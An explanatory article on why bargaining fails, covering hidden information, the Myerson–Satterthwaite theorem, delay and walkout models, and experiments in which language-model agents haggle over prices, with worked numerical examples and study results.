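# Why negotiating agents fail: hidden information, deadlock and the role of third parties

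## What counts as a failed negotiation

In bargaining, parties who could gain from dealing with each other settle whether to do so and on what terms. Examples include house sales, wage rounds between employers and unions, and trade talks between states. The modern economic theory begins with Nash (1950), whose paper *The Bargaining Problem* describes two individuals with the chance to "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". The difficulty is that several deals could benefit both sides, and each side prefers a different one.

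Researchers have recently run the same kind of bargaining with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They give each model a role, a price limit and a goal, and let two of them haggle in writing. These talks can fail in several ways, most of which can't be detected by counting deals. Ending without a deal is sometimes the correct outcome, and a quick deal can leave one side worse off than no deal would have.

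### Reservation values and surplus

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a supplier agent and a purchaser agent bargain over the price of an item. The supplier's cost was 40, and the purchaser would pay at most 120. These are their reservation values, the worst price each would still accept. Any price between them leaves both parties better off than no sale. The difference, 80, is the surplus, the total gain from a deal.

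A reservation value usually reflects what a party could do elsewhere. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer can get on the open market for $2.00 and the seller can sell there for $1.00, so neither has reason to accept a worse price from the other. A party's disagreement payoff is what it ends up with if the talks fail. In the running example both disagreement payoffs are zero, because the seller never makes the item and the buyer keeps the money.

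The price determines how the buyer and seller divide the surplus. If the seller's cost is c, the buyer's ceiling is m and the price is p, the seller's share is (p − c)/(m − c) and the buyer gets the rest.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.75 |

The two gains add up to 80 in every row.

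### Four kinds of failure

An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal. It is a failure if some price would have benefited both sides. Here, any price between 40 and 120 would have done so, and an impasse loses the entire gain of 80. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measured how often such failures occur in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, all from 2025 or earlier. When a deal could benefit both sides, the models reached one in 86% to 98% of their negotiations, depending on the model and whether it was buying or selling.

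The condition "where a deal could benefit both sides" matters because sometimes no such deal exists. If the seller's cost in the example were 100 and the buyer's ceiling were 90, no price would suit both, any sale would leave the pair 10 worse off in total, and walking away would be the right result. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately set the cost above the ceiling in 200 of the 600 product listings that each pair of models negotiated over in the tournament. A flawless pair would therefore have reached a deal in two thirds of its talks, and a pair that reached one in all of them would have done worse. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the talks could have produced a deal that benefited both sides.

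Delay is a different kind of loss, because the parties do agree. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) starts its survey of the theory from strikes and long lawsuits, where both sides would have been better off settling on the same terms at the outset. Suppose that each round of waiting shrinks the value of a deal by a tenth. At a price of 80 in the first round, buyer and seller gain 40 each. At the same price in the fifth round, they gain about 26 each. The delay has removed about 28 of the original total gain of 80, even though the talks succeeded and the split is even.

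An experiment's rules determine whether it can detect this loss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, includes separate patience parameters for the buyer and the seller in the agents' instructions. Bergemann and colleagues do not penalize delay, so a deal in the ninth round pays the same as it would have in the second. Under such rules, holding out may even improve an agent's result. In their tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished its talks sooner than any other buyer and captured the smallest share of the surplus.

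A negotiation can also fail by producing a deal that loses money for one side. If buyer and seller in the running example settle at 130, the buyer is 10 worse off than with no deal and the seller is 90 better off. Economists call a deal individually rational when it leaves no party worse off than refusing, and this one is not. The total gain is still 80, so the problem would not show up in a measure of joint gain alone.

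Bergemann and colleagues found loss-making deals in under 1% of the talks where a surplus existed. Most such deals came in talks with no surplus, and the losses fell mainly on sellers. As a seller in those talks, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss-making price 2.3% of the time overall but 11.5% of the time against o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each pairing had 200 no-surplus listings, so both percentages come to 23 deals, and all of GPT-4.1's losses as a seller in these talks came against o3. Its low average rate therefore hides a weakness against a strong opponent.

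Training can produce the same kind of harm. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit as a seller, one version pushed the average price of its deals above the buyer's limit. Some benchmarks count such losses in the score. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run an online business and buy from suppliers, a purchase counts as negative if the price is above the item's value to the buyer.

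The last kind of failure, the lopsided split, is the hardest to classify. At a price of 118, the seller gains 78 and the buyer gains 2. They have agreed without delay and realized the full surplus of 80. The deal is efficient in the economist's sense, since no other price could make the buyer better off without costing the seller the same amount. Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that once the parties have a deal, total welfare does not depend on the price, which only moves money between them.

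Splits vary widely in practice. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the best buyer result was 61.8% of the surplus and the worst was 11.6%, which would mean prices of about 71 and 111 in the running example. Someone whose agent pays 111 has good reason to call that a failure, but a regulator who cares only about total gains does not.

This ambiguity affects Huang and colleagues' definition of information asymmetry exploitation, which matters later. They say it occurs when an agent uses knowledge the other side lacks to raise its own payoff, *and* collective welfare falls as a result. But the index they report is the seller's share of the surplus, calculated only for deals that close below the buyer's ceiling. If welfare means total gains, a high share meets the first condition but doesn't show whether the second is met. Showing a joint loss would require talks that collapsed, or a definition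 of welfare that gives weight to fairness.

An agent that demands nearly all of the surplus risks reaching no deal. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the agents that captured the most per deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until a session collapsed, though every model settled at least 96% of the sessions it concluded with honest suppliers. But in the tournament, o3 had both the largest surplus shares and the highest deal rates, apparently because as a seller it opened at about three times its cost and then conceded fast enough to close.

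### The Nash bargaining solution

We need a standard to judge whether a split is lopsided, and the usual one is Nash's. Nash asked what two bargainers should expect to get if they are fully rational, equally skilled, and know each other's preferences. He set three conditions for an answer. First, no other available deal is one that both would prefer. Second, if the parties would choose a deal from a large set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Third, both sides should gain the same when their situations are the same.

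Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions: choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. In the running example this means maximising

(p − 40) × (120 − p).

The product of the buyer's and seller's gains is 1,200 at a price of 60 and again at 100. Setting its derivative, 160 − 2p, to zero gives p = 80, where each side gains 40 and the product is at its maximum, 1,600.

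The disagreement payoffs affect the price this formula gives. Suppose another customer offers the seller 60. If the negotiation fails, the seller now gains 20 instead of zero, so the seller's reservation value rises to 60 and the expression to maximise becomes (p − 60) × (120 − p). The solution moves to 90. The outside offer has raised the price by 10, even though the seller is no better at bargaining and the item is worth no more to the buyer.

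Equal money gains are also a special case. As Nash noted, they follow when both sides can pay in money and value it in proportion to its amount. In his barter example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without money. Under the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units of satisfaction better off and Jack 5. Each man's satisfaction is measured on his own scale, so these figures do not show that Bill did better. For a sale at a single price, the Nash solution is the midpoint between the two reservation values, and most experiments with language models use it that way. It is a benchmark for a fair result under idealised conditions. Real bargainers rarely meet those conditions, most often because they don't know enough about the other side.

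### Who knows what

Under complete information, both parties know that the cost is 40 and the ceiling is 120. They may still disagree about the split, but neither can bluff about its limit.

Under one-sided private information, one party knows both price limits and the other knows only its own. For example, the seller may know that the buyer will pay at most 120, while the buyer can only guess the seller's cost. The hidden fact can also be something other than a price limit. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, while the seller knows only how likely each is.

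In negotiations with two-sided private information, each party knows its own limit and has to guess the other's, as buyers and sellers at a market stall usually do. Huang and colleagues used this as the baseline in their experiment, then moved towards the one-sided case by telling the supplier progressively more about the purchaser. They first gave a vague hint of urgency, then confirmed that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and finally revealed the purchaser's upper limit.

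Two-sided cases also differ in whether the parties know that a deal is possible. In the rice scenario that Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave their agents, the seller's limit always lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so an agent could work out from the ranges that a price of $2.10 would suit every possible pair. In the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, the ranges overlapped, so no agent could be sure that a deal was possible. The second situation is harder because, as Ausubel and colleagues explain, when the parties are unsure whether any gain exists, no voluntary and unsubsidised set of rules can guarantee that they trade exactly when both could gain.

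### How a language-model negotiation runs

Bergemann and colleagues use a set-up typical of recent experiments. Each agent receives private instructions, called a system prompt, that give its role, its reservation value, how to compute its gain, and what the item is. The instructions also include expert advice, such as to open aggressively and concede gradually, so the results reflect this advice as well as the model.

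The seller posts a listing price, the buyer responds, and they take turns. On each turn, an agent writes reasoning that the other side never sees, then acts using a fixed set of commands: make an offer, accept or reject an offer, send a message, look up past market prices, wait, or quit. The talks end when someone accepts or quits, or after ten rounds.

Separating offers from messages makes it clear whether the parties reached a deal. If a seller writes "I could perhaps see my way to 75", one person scoring the transcript may read it as an offer and another as a hint or a bluff. When only the offer command is binding, a program can compute every gain and loss exactly, and the agents can still flatter, plead and mislead in their messages.

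Other experiments use different rules, which affect the failures that can occur. Miceli-Barone and colleagues have both agents name a price simultaneously, for up to six rounds. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's demand, they trade at the midpoint. Huang and colleagues let the supplier speak first in each of ten rounds and require the two prices to match. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) replaces one of the two models with a programmed opponent whose behaviour the experimenters control, and asks the agent to estimate the opponent's hidden type with each message and move. The experimenters can then tell whether a bad result came from a wrong guess about the opponent or from poor play despite a correct guess.

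Scoring usually starts with the agreement rate and the surplus share, but either can mislead on its own. An agent that takes 90% of the surplus in its deals can still earn little overall if few of its talks close. Bergemann and colleagues therefore multiply the two measures, and they count loss-making deals separately. As a buyer, o3 took 47.2% of the surplus in its deals and closed 98.0% of the talks where a deal was possible, for a score of 46.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24.3% and closed 86.4%, for a score of 21.0%.

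In all of these experiments, the two agents negotiate alone, and if they stall, they run out of rounds. Human disputants who stall often bring in a third party. A mediator carries messages or proposes terms but cannot impose them. An arbitrator makes a decision that binds both sides.

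## Why private information rules out guaranteed efficient trade

Two bargainers can both negotiate well and still miss a deal that would have benefited them, even if only one fact is hidden. Suppose a seller has an item that is worth nothing to her, and the buyer's value for it, which only he knows, is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100. A sale would always create a gain, so the efficient outcome is for them to trade whatever the buyer's value is.

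The seller names one price, p, and the buyer accepts or refuses it. He buys if his value is above p, which has a probability of (100 − p)/100, so the seller expects to earn p(100 − p)/100. This is 24 at a price of 40 or 60, and reaches its maximum of 25 at a price of 50. She therefore charges 50 and loses half of the beneficial trades, but only a quarter of the surplus, because the buyers who refuse are the ones who value the item least. Selling to everyone would create an average gain of 50, while a price of 50 creates 37.5, of which the seller gets 25 and the buyer 12.5. After a refusal, she would like to cut her price, but a buyer who expects a cut will wait for it, a problem that arises in bargaining over many rounds.

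Letting the buyer make the only offer would avoid this loss. He can offer a price just above zero, and the seller will accept. The buyer gets nearly all the surplus, but none of it is lost. This works for any seller's cost that the buyer knows. If the cost were 30, every buyer who valued the item above 30 would offer 30 and get it. So when only one party has private information, letting that party make the offer guarantees efficient trade, but no rule guarantees it when both do.

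### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one seller, one buyer and a single object. Their theorem rests on two premises about the traders and three demands on the mechanism:

- Independent private values. Each trader knows their own value and knows the other's only as a range of possibilities with probabilities attached. The seller's cost gives no clue to the buyer's value, so nobody can check one trader's report against the other's.
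- Overlapping ranges. Some of the seller's possible costs are higher than some of the buyer's possible values, so a deal may or may not be worth making. Every figure within a trader's range is possible.
- Incentive compatibility. Each trader does best by reporting their true value, provided the other does the same.
- Individual rationality. A trader who knows their own value, but not yet the other's, must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.
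- Budget balance. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Under these conditions, no mechanism can ensure that trade occurs whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost and never otherwise. The proof also assumes that both traders are risk neutral and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them.

The theorem covers haggling, auctions and any other bargaining procedure, even though traders report their values in few of them. This follows from the revelation principle. Once both traders have settled on their best strategies for a procedure, each could instead give their true value to a machine that plays their strategy for them. If a trader could gain by lying to the machine, they could also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure, so their strategy was not the best one. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which the traders report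 their values honestly. If no honest-reporting mechanism is efficient, no other procedure is either.

### Why honesty costs more than trade creates

To see why the premises clash, suppose the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with a value of 0.60 gets the object whenever the cost is below 0.60, which happens 60% of the time.

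A buyer with a value of 0.61 could pretend that his value is 0.60. He would then get the object as often as a buyer who really valued it at 0.60, for the same expected payment, and would be 0.01 better off each time he got it. He therefore has no reason to lie only if telling the truth gives him an expected gain at least 0.006 higher than that buyer's. The same applies to every small step up the range of values. Since a buyer with a value of zero must not expect a loss, adding up the steps shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2. Averaged over all buyers, that is 1/6.

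Similarly, a seller with cost c sells with probability 1 − c and must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. To keep both traders honest, the mechanism must therefore give them a combined average gain of at least 1/3. Trade is beneficial only half the time, and the average gain is 1/3 when it is. Trade therefore creates only 1/6 on average, which leaves the mechanism at least 1/6 short.

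Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this shortfall is the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. For other distributions, let F(t) be the probability that the seller's cost is below t, and G(t) the probability that the buyer's value is below t. The required subsidy is the integral of F(t)(1 − G(t)) from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. It is positive whenever the ranges of cost and value overlap.

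One payment scheme shows why the subsidy is so large. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, and an outsider covers the difference. Each trader's report affects whether they trade but not the price they pay or receive, so neither has a reason to lie. Both traders gain the full surplus, v − c, so the outsider must contribute an amount equal to the whole surplus.

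### The best that sealed bids can do

Perfect efficiency is impossible without a subsidy, so the practical question is how close a real procedure can get. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a simple procedure in which buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, they don't trade. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had language models bargain under the same rule.

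This procedure would be efficient if both traders wrote down their true values. But suppose the seller does so and the buyer's value is 0.90. If he bids 0.89 instead of 0.90, he loses only the trades with sellers whose costs lie between those figures, which would have earned him almost nothing, and he pays 0.005 less in every other trade. He gains by lowering his bid until it reaches 0.60, where the profit he gives up on lost trades equals what he saves on the rest. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than her cost.

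When both adjust to each other in this way, and both values are uniform between 0 and 1, one pair of strategies is stable:

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's cost is 0.3, the bid is about 0.68 and the ask is 0.45, so they trade at about 0.57. If the value is 0.7 and the cost is 0.5, the bid is 0.55 and the ask is about 0.58, so they don't trade and forgo a gain of 0.2. In general, the bid reaches the ask only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4.

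This condition excludes the least valuable 44% of beneficial trades. Expected gains are 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure yields higher expected gains in this uniform case. They also found that, whatever the rules, completed trades must have an average surplus of at least 1/2, although the average over all beneficial pairs is only 1/3. Some pairs with little to gain must fail to trade, because otherwise other traders would have an incentive to misreport their values.

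If the traders who bid 0.55 and asked 0.58 saw each other's prices afterwards, they could work out the values of 0.7 and 0.5, realize they had missed a deal, and want to try again. But if they had expected a second chance, they would have chosen different first bids. The 84% limit also applies to procedures with many rounds.

The table compares the sealed-bid game with other rules for the same uniform case. Under the last rule, the traders can deal with each other only through a broker, who sets terms to maximise his own profit.

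| Rule | When they trade | Share of beneficial trades made | Share of possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside subsidy of 1/6 | v > c | 100% | 100% |
| Sealed bids, midpoint price | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c ≤ 1/2 ≤ v | 50% | 75% |
| One take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller | v ≥ (1 + c)/2 | 50% | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | v − c ≥ 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

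The fixed price gives neither side a reason to lie, since no report can change it, but it realises less of the surplus than the sealed bids, even though there the buyer bids below their true value and the seller asks for more than theirs. Trade through the broker realises the least. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that he has to restrict trade to make money, and in this example he keeps half of the gains that remain. Adding a third party can therefore make bargaining less efficient if that party profits from the gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

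### What happens when a premise is dropped

Dropping budget balance restores efficiency, but an outsider must pay the subsidy. The traders can also easily cheat the payment rule described above. If the buyer reports 1 and the seller reports 0, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives 1, and the two can share the outsider's money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* mentions a less demanding arrangement by McAfee, in which a third agent who knows neither value can pay money in or take it out. This can make efficient trade possible when the gains the traders expect beforehand are large.

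Compulsory participation also makes efficient trade possible. Before 1983, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had designed efficient mechanisms that induced honest reporting and needed no subsidy, but some traders could expect to lose by taking part. In the uniform example, each trader could pay an entry fee of 1/12 to cover the 1/6 shortfall. A buyer with value v would then expect to gain v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41, so a buyer with such a low value would opt out if he could. Before learning his value, however, he would have agreed to join because his expected gain was 1/12. A contract signed before the traders learn their values can therefore guarantee efficient trade when later bargaining can't, as can, in principle, a body with the power to make binding decisions.

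The theorem also assumes that the seller starts with the whole object. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that efficient trade can be guaranteed in some cases where ownership is shared. Suppose two partners each own half of a firm, and the one who values it more should end up with all of it. Neither knows in advance whether she will be the buyer or the seller. A partner who overstates her value may get a higher price if she sells, but she may also pay more if she buys, so the temptations to lie partly cancel out.

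In the earlier calculation, values for the whole firm were uniform between 0 and 1. If each partner owns half, giving both a reason to report their values honestly takes 1/12 on average, down from 1/3 when one of them owned everything. Giving the partner who values the firm more the other partner's half creates an average gain of 1/6, which more than covers the 1/12. Efficient trade is possible in this example as long as each partner starts with at least about 21% of the firm.

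Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, question the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader in every situation. They suppose instead that the object is a normal good, meaning that people want it more as they get richer. Efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect the traders' preferences too strongly. The restriction to two traders also matters, since several results they review show that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

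The premise about ranges matters most for experiments with language models. If the seller's highest possible cost is no higher than the buyer's lowest possible value, both sides will always accept a fixed price between the two, neither can gain by lying, and no outsider has to pay. Efficient trade can also be guaranteed in some special cases where the ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. A price of 2, which either side may refuse, produces a trade exactly when there is a gain from trading. The theorem applies again if every cost and value in between has even a small probability.

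Many language-model tests guarantee a gain from trade, including Miceli-Barone and colleagues' rice scenario and Huang and colleagues' experiment. The theorem doesn't rule out success in these tests, so it can't explain an impasse in them.

Private information may still contribute to such an impasse. Suppose a rice seller has a limit of $2.00 and can make only one offer, and every buyer limit from $2.10 to $3.00 is equally likely. She maximises her expected profit by asking for $2.50, which 44% of buyers will refuse. Like the seller with the posted price of 50, she risks losing the deal to get a better price. A different rule would prevent these lost deals.

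The ranges overlap in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, so some of the models' failures to reach beneficial deals could be unavoidable in the theorem's sense. But we can't use the uniform example to estimate how many, because the unavoidable loss, which was tiny among used-car dealers, depends heavily on how the values are distributed.

### Used-car dealers lose more than the theorem requires

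*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) studies about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at American wholesale auctions between 2007 and 2010. Roughly half of the sellers were car dealers, and the rest were fleet and lease sellers, such as banks, manufacturers and rental companies. Each seller sets a secret minimum price before the auction. If the highest bid is lower, the auction house phones the seller, who can accept the bid, quit or make a counteroffer. If the seller makes a counteroffer, the auction house phones the buyer, usually two or three hours later, and the two sides take turns until one accepts or quits. Most negotiations are short. Among the dealers' cars, only one reached a tenth turn, and it ended with an agreed price $2,600 above the auction bid.

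The records contain every phone offer but not what the car was worth to each side. Larsen estimated the buyers' values from the auction bids and put upper and lower bounds on the sellers' values from their responses to the first offer. A seller who accepts $6,000, for instance, can't value the car at more than that. Larsen used these estimates to compare the actual bargaining with what would happen if the car sold whenever the buyer valued it more, and with the best that any mechanism could achieve under the theorem's conditions. The results are ranges because the sellers' values are known only within bounds.

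For cars sold by dealers, perfect trade would have created gains of $2,442 to $5,045 per negotiation. The best feasible mechanism would have fallen short by only $9 to $59. The actual bargaining fell short by $422 to $1,139, or 17% to 23% of the possible gains. For cars from fleet and lease sellers, the loss was 12% to 20%. About 35% of the dealers' negotiations failed, and in roughly half of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

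The unavoidable loss is small because most sellers in this market value their cars well below what most buyers would pay. The ranges of buyers' and sellers' values overlap, as the theorem requires, but few buyer-seller pairs have both values in the overlap. The deals that the best feasible mechanism would miss also offer little gain.

Most of the loss is still unexplained, and Larsen offers three possible reasons. The traders may have fallen into one of the many inefficient patterns of play that alternating offers allow. The alternating-offer procedure may be inefficient however people play it. Or the theoretical standard may be unrealistic, since it requires everyone to know the distributions of values and to understand that honesty is in their interest. The data can't show which is right, and Larsen points out that all three problems might disappear if the traders had complete information.

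If the seller instead made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, total gains would come close to the best feasible level. But the buyer's expected gain would drop from more than $800 to between $474 and $649, and the auction house needs buyers to keep coming. The estimates assume that traders' values are independent once everyone has taken the car's visible features into account, though Larsen concedes that traders likely share some uncertainty about what a car is worth.

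### Talking can beat the limit

In laboratory experiments, people sometimes do better than the theorem's limit. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), Valley, Thompson and colleagues had people play the sealed-bid game with private values on both sides and let some of them talk first. Those who talked realised more of the surplus than any equilibrium allows, especially when they met face to face. The experimenters attribute this to "dyadic strategies", in which the two players use the conversation to coordinate on a single price that reflects both their values. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication in the same kind of game, and also reported that communication helps people outperform the economic prediction.

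These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers procedures that include conversation but assumes that people lie whenever lying benefits them. If traders who talk beat the limit, some of them must be telling the truth when a lie would have earned them more. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* models this by adding a small proportion of traders who always reveal their true values and say that they are keen to trade. The remaining traders are still strategic and use the conversation to signal a tougher position, but a few honest traders are enough to reconcile the theory with the experiments.

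Larsen's traders had less opportunity for this kind of exchange. The auction house passed offers between them by phone and discouraged them from meeting in person, partly because they might settle privately to avoid its fees. That may be one reason they fell short of a limit that laboratory subjects can exceed.

Written messages also help in real markets. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) studies a change that eBay made in Germany on May 23, 2016, which let people haggling on the desktop site attach messages to their offers. Users of the mobile app still could not. The paper compares the two groups before and after the change and finds that using messages raised the chance of a deal by eight percentage points. Normally 44% of bargaining sessions succeeded, so this was a 14% reduction in breakdowns. The effect grew over the first four weeks, apparently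 because sellers needed time to learn what to write. The data don't show what each item was worth to the two sides, so nobody can say how close these bargainers came to the theoretical limit.

People are less forthcoming when they submit only a number. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, an experimental study of sealed bids, found that people kept shading their offers even under rules that made truthful offers their best choice whatever the other side did. A mechanism that rewards honesty will not deliver its theoretical gains if its users don't believe that honesty is in their interest.

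## Delay and walkouts as signals of hidden values

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem limits how much of the surplus bargainers can realise, but it doesn't describe what they do after a refusal. Most of them make another offer, and each round of waiting leaves them worse off. Economists have used this loss to explain why people who eventually agree often take so long to do so.

### When nothing is hidden, agreement is immediate

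Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The player who receives a proposal either accepts it or refuses and makes the next one. There is no limit on the number of rounds. In the best-known version, both players discount the future by a factor d, so a gain of 1 in the next round is worth d now. In the earlier example of delay, d was 0.9.

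Suppose that whoever is proposing can expect a share x of the pie. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and gets x then, which is worth dx now. He therefore accepts any offer of at least dx, and the proposer has no reason to give him more. She keeps 1 − dx. Since every proposer is in the same position, x = 1 − dx, which gives

x = 1/(1 + d).

The responder gets the rest, d/(1 + d), and the game ends in the first round.

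This derivation assumes that a proposer always expects the same share. Shaked and Sutton found a proof that doesn't need this assumption, which Rasmusen (2001) recommends as easier than Rubinstein's own. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer could get in any equilibrium. A responder gains at most dM by refusing, so the proposer gets at least 1 − dM. The responder also gains at least dm by refusing, so the proposer gets at most 1 − dm. Both limits hold only if M and m equal 1/(1 + d).

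In the running example, with a cost of 40, a ceiling of 120 and d = 0.9, a seller who makes the first offer gets 42.1 of the surplus of 80, so the price is 82.1. If the buyer goes first, the price is 77.9. As d approaches 1, both prices approach 80, the Nash solution.

Unequal patience affects the split much more than going first does. If the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.4, the seller gets 94% of the surplus when she proposes first and 84% when the buyer does. The other side still accepts the first offer, so the threat of delay determines the price even though no delay occurs.

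### Why a low-value buyer has to wait

Now suppose the buyer knows the seller's cost of 40, but the seller doesn't know the buyer's ceiling. It is 120 with probability 0.4 and 60 with probability 0.6. The seller makes all the offers, and d is 0.9 for both.

A buyer with a ceiling of 60 would like to tell the seller so, but a buyer with a ceiling of 120 could say the same thing. Waiting is harder to fake because it costs the high-value buyer more. He gains 60 if he buys at a price of 60, and getting that price one round later costs him 6, a tenth of that gain. The low-value buyer gains nothing at that price, so he loses nothing by waiting for it.

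The seller's best plan is to ask for 66 first, then 60 if the buyer refuses. The high-value buyer gains 54 if he accepts the first offer. If he holds out, he gains 60 a round later, which is also worth 54 now, so he may as well accept. The low-value buyer refuses, which is convincing evidence that his ceiling is 60.

This plan earns the seller 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 20 = 21.2 on average, compared with 20 if she asked for 60 at the start. The delay destroys 1.2 of an expected surplus of 44. Ausubel and colleagues solve the general case with two types of buyer. The seller lowers her price in more steps as high-value buyers become more common. If half the buyers had a ceiling of 120, she would ask for 71.4, then 66, then 60, and some high-value buyers would refuse the first price.

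Refusal works as a signal here because discounting makes delay worse for a buyer who has more to gain. If each round cost every buyer the same fixed fee, waiting would reveal nothing about a buyer's value. Ausubel and colleagues describe a 1986 model by Perry, with fixed fees and hidden values on both sides, in which any trade happens in the first round but too few trades happen.

### The Coase conjecture

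A seller who could commit to never lowering her price would ask for 120, sell only to high-value buyers and earn 32 on average instead of 21.2. Without that commitment, high-value buyers know that after a refusal she would want to lower her price to earn the remaining 20 from a low-value buyer.

Faster offers weaken her further. If the rounds are so close together that d is 0.99, she can ask for only 60.6 at the start. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its market power in this way, and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved a version for bargaining in 1986. They assumed that every possible buyer values the item above its cost by at least some fixed amount. Then, as the time between offers shrinks, the opening price falls toward the lowest value a buyer could have, and the parties trade almost at once.

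In the example, bargaining takes at most two rounds, however patient the parties are. If both rounds fit into a minute, the parties lose almost nothing from the delay. Private information therefore does not easily explain long disputes.

The seller in the earlier example, whose buyers had values from 0 to 100, would charge 50 if she could commit to one price. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, at an interest rate of 10% a year, she would open at 4.2 if she could make a new offer every week and at 1.63 if she could make one every day. But this calculation assumes that a buyer judges each price without regard to how quickly the seller has lowered her price. Without that assumption, she may be able to lower it very slowly, because any faster cut would convince the buyer that she will soon sell for almost nothing. She can then earn nearly as much as by sticking to 50, and some buyers wait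 a long time. This strategy works only if buyers' values can be arbitrarily close to her cost. Otherwise the bargaining has a last round, and both sides can reason backwards from it.

Admati and Perry (1987) obtained long delays in another way, by letting a party who refuses an offer break off contact for as long as he likes. If the ceilings are again 120 and 60 and high-value buyers are common, the seller opens at 82.1, the price she would get if she knew the buyer's ceiling was 120. The high-value buyer accepts, and the low-value buyer walks out. He stays away long enough that a high-value buyer would not find it worthwhile to copy him, then returns and offers 49.5, which the seller accepts.

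A high-value buyer gains 37.9 by accepting at once and would gain 70.5 at the later price. The walkout must therefore last until the deal has lost about 46% of its value, or roughly six rounds. Quicker offers hardly reduce this loss, which approaches 43% as d approaches 1.

The weak point of this model is that its result depends on the buyer being able to make himself unreachable after he walks out. Once he has left, the seller knows that his ceiling is 60, and both would gain by settling immediately. But if he answered her call, high-value buyers would walk out too, and walking out would no longer show that a buyer's ceiling is low.

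### Pretending to be stubborn

Delay can also occur when both sides know exactly what the deal is worth. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul suppose that each bargainer thinks there is a small chance that the other is a stubborn type who never accepts less than a fixed share. A flexible bargainer can then gain by pretending to be stubborn.

Suppose that two flexible bargainers each demand 60 of a surplus of 80. A bargainer who gives in gets 20, and one who outlasts the other gets 60. If d is 0.9, waiting another round reduces the value of the 20 by about 2. Since outlasting the other side brings an extra 40, waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least about a 5% chance of giving in during that round. In equilibrium, both give in at about that rate, so the standoff can last many rounds. Each expects only 20, the same as from conceding at once, so together they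 lose half of the surplus. Abreu and Gul found that this loss disappears as stubborn types become very rare, provided that the bargainers can choose among many possible demands.

### Strikes

Strikes are a natural test because they are costly and leave good records. Kennan and Wilson's *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (1989) compared the predictions of three kinds of model with studies of strikes in Canada and the United States. In screening models, the union doesn't know how much the firm can pay and lowers its demand step by step, like the seller who asked for 66 and then 60. In signalling models, the firm stays silent until a low offer becomes believable, like Admati and Perry's buyer. In attrition models, each side tries to outlast the other.

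Unions strike in only 10% to 20% of contract negotiations. Strikes are more frequent but shorter in good times, and the longer a strike has lasted, the less likely the parties usually are to settle soon. Attrition models predict that one side wins everything, but wage talks typically end in a compromise. The standard signalling model predicts a dispute in more than half of all negotiations, well above the observed rate, although adding a fixed cost of starting a strike can lower the prediction to any level.

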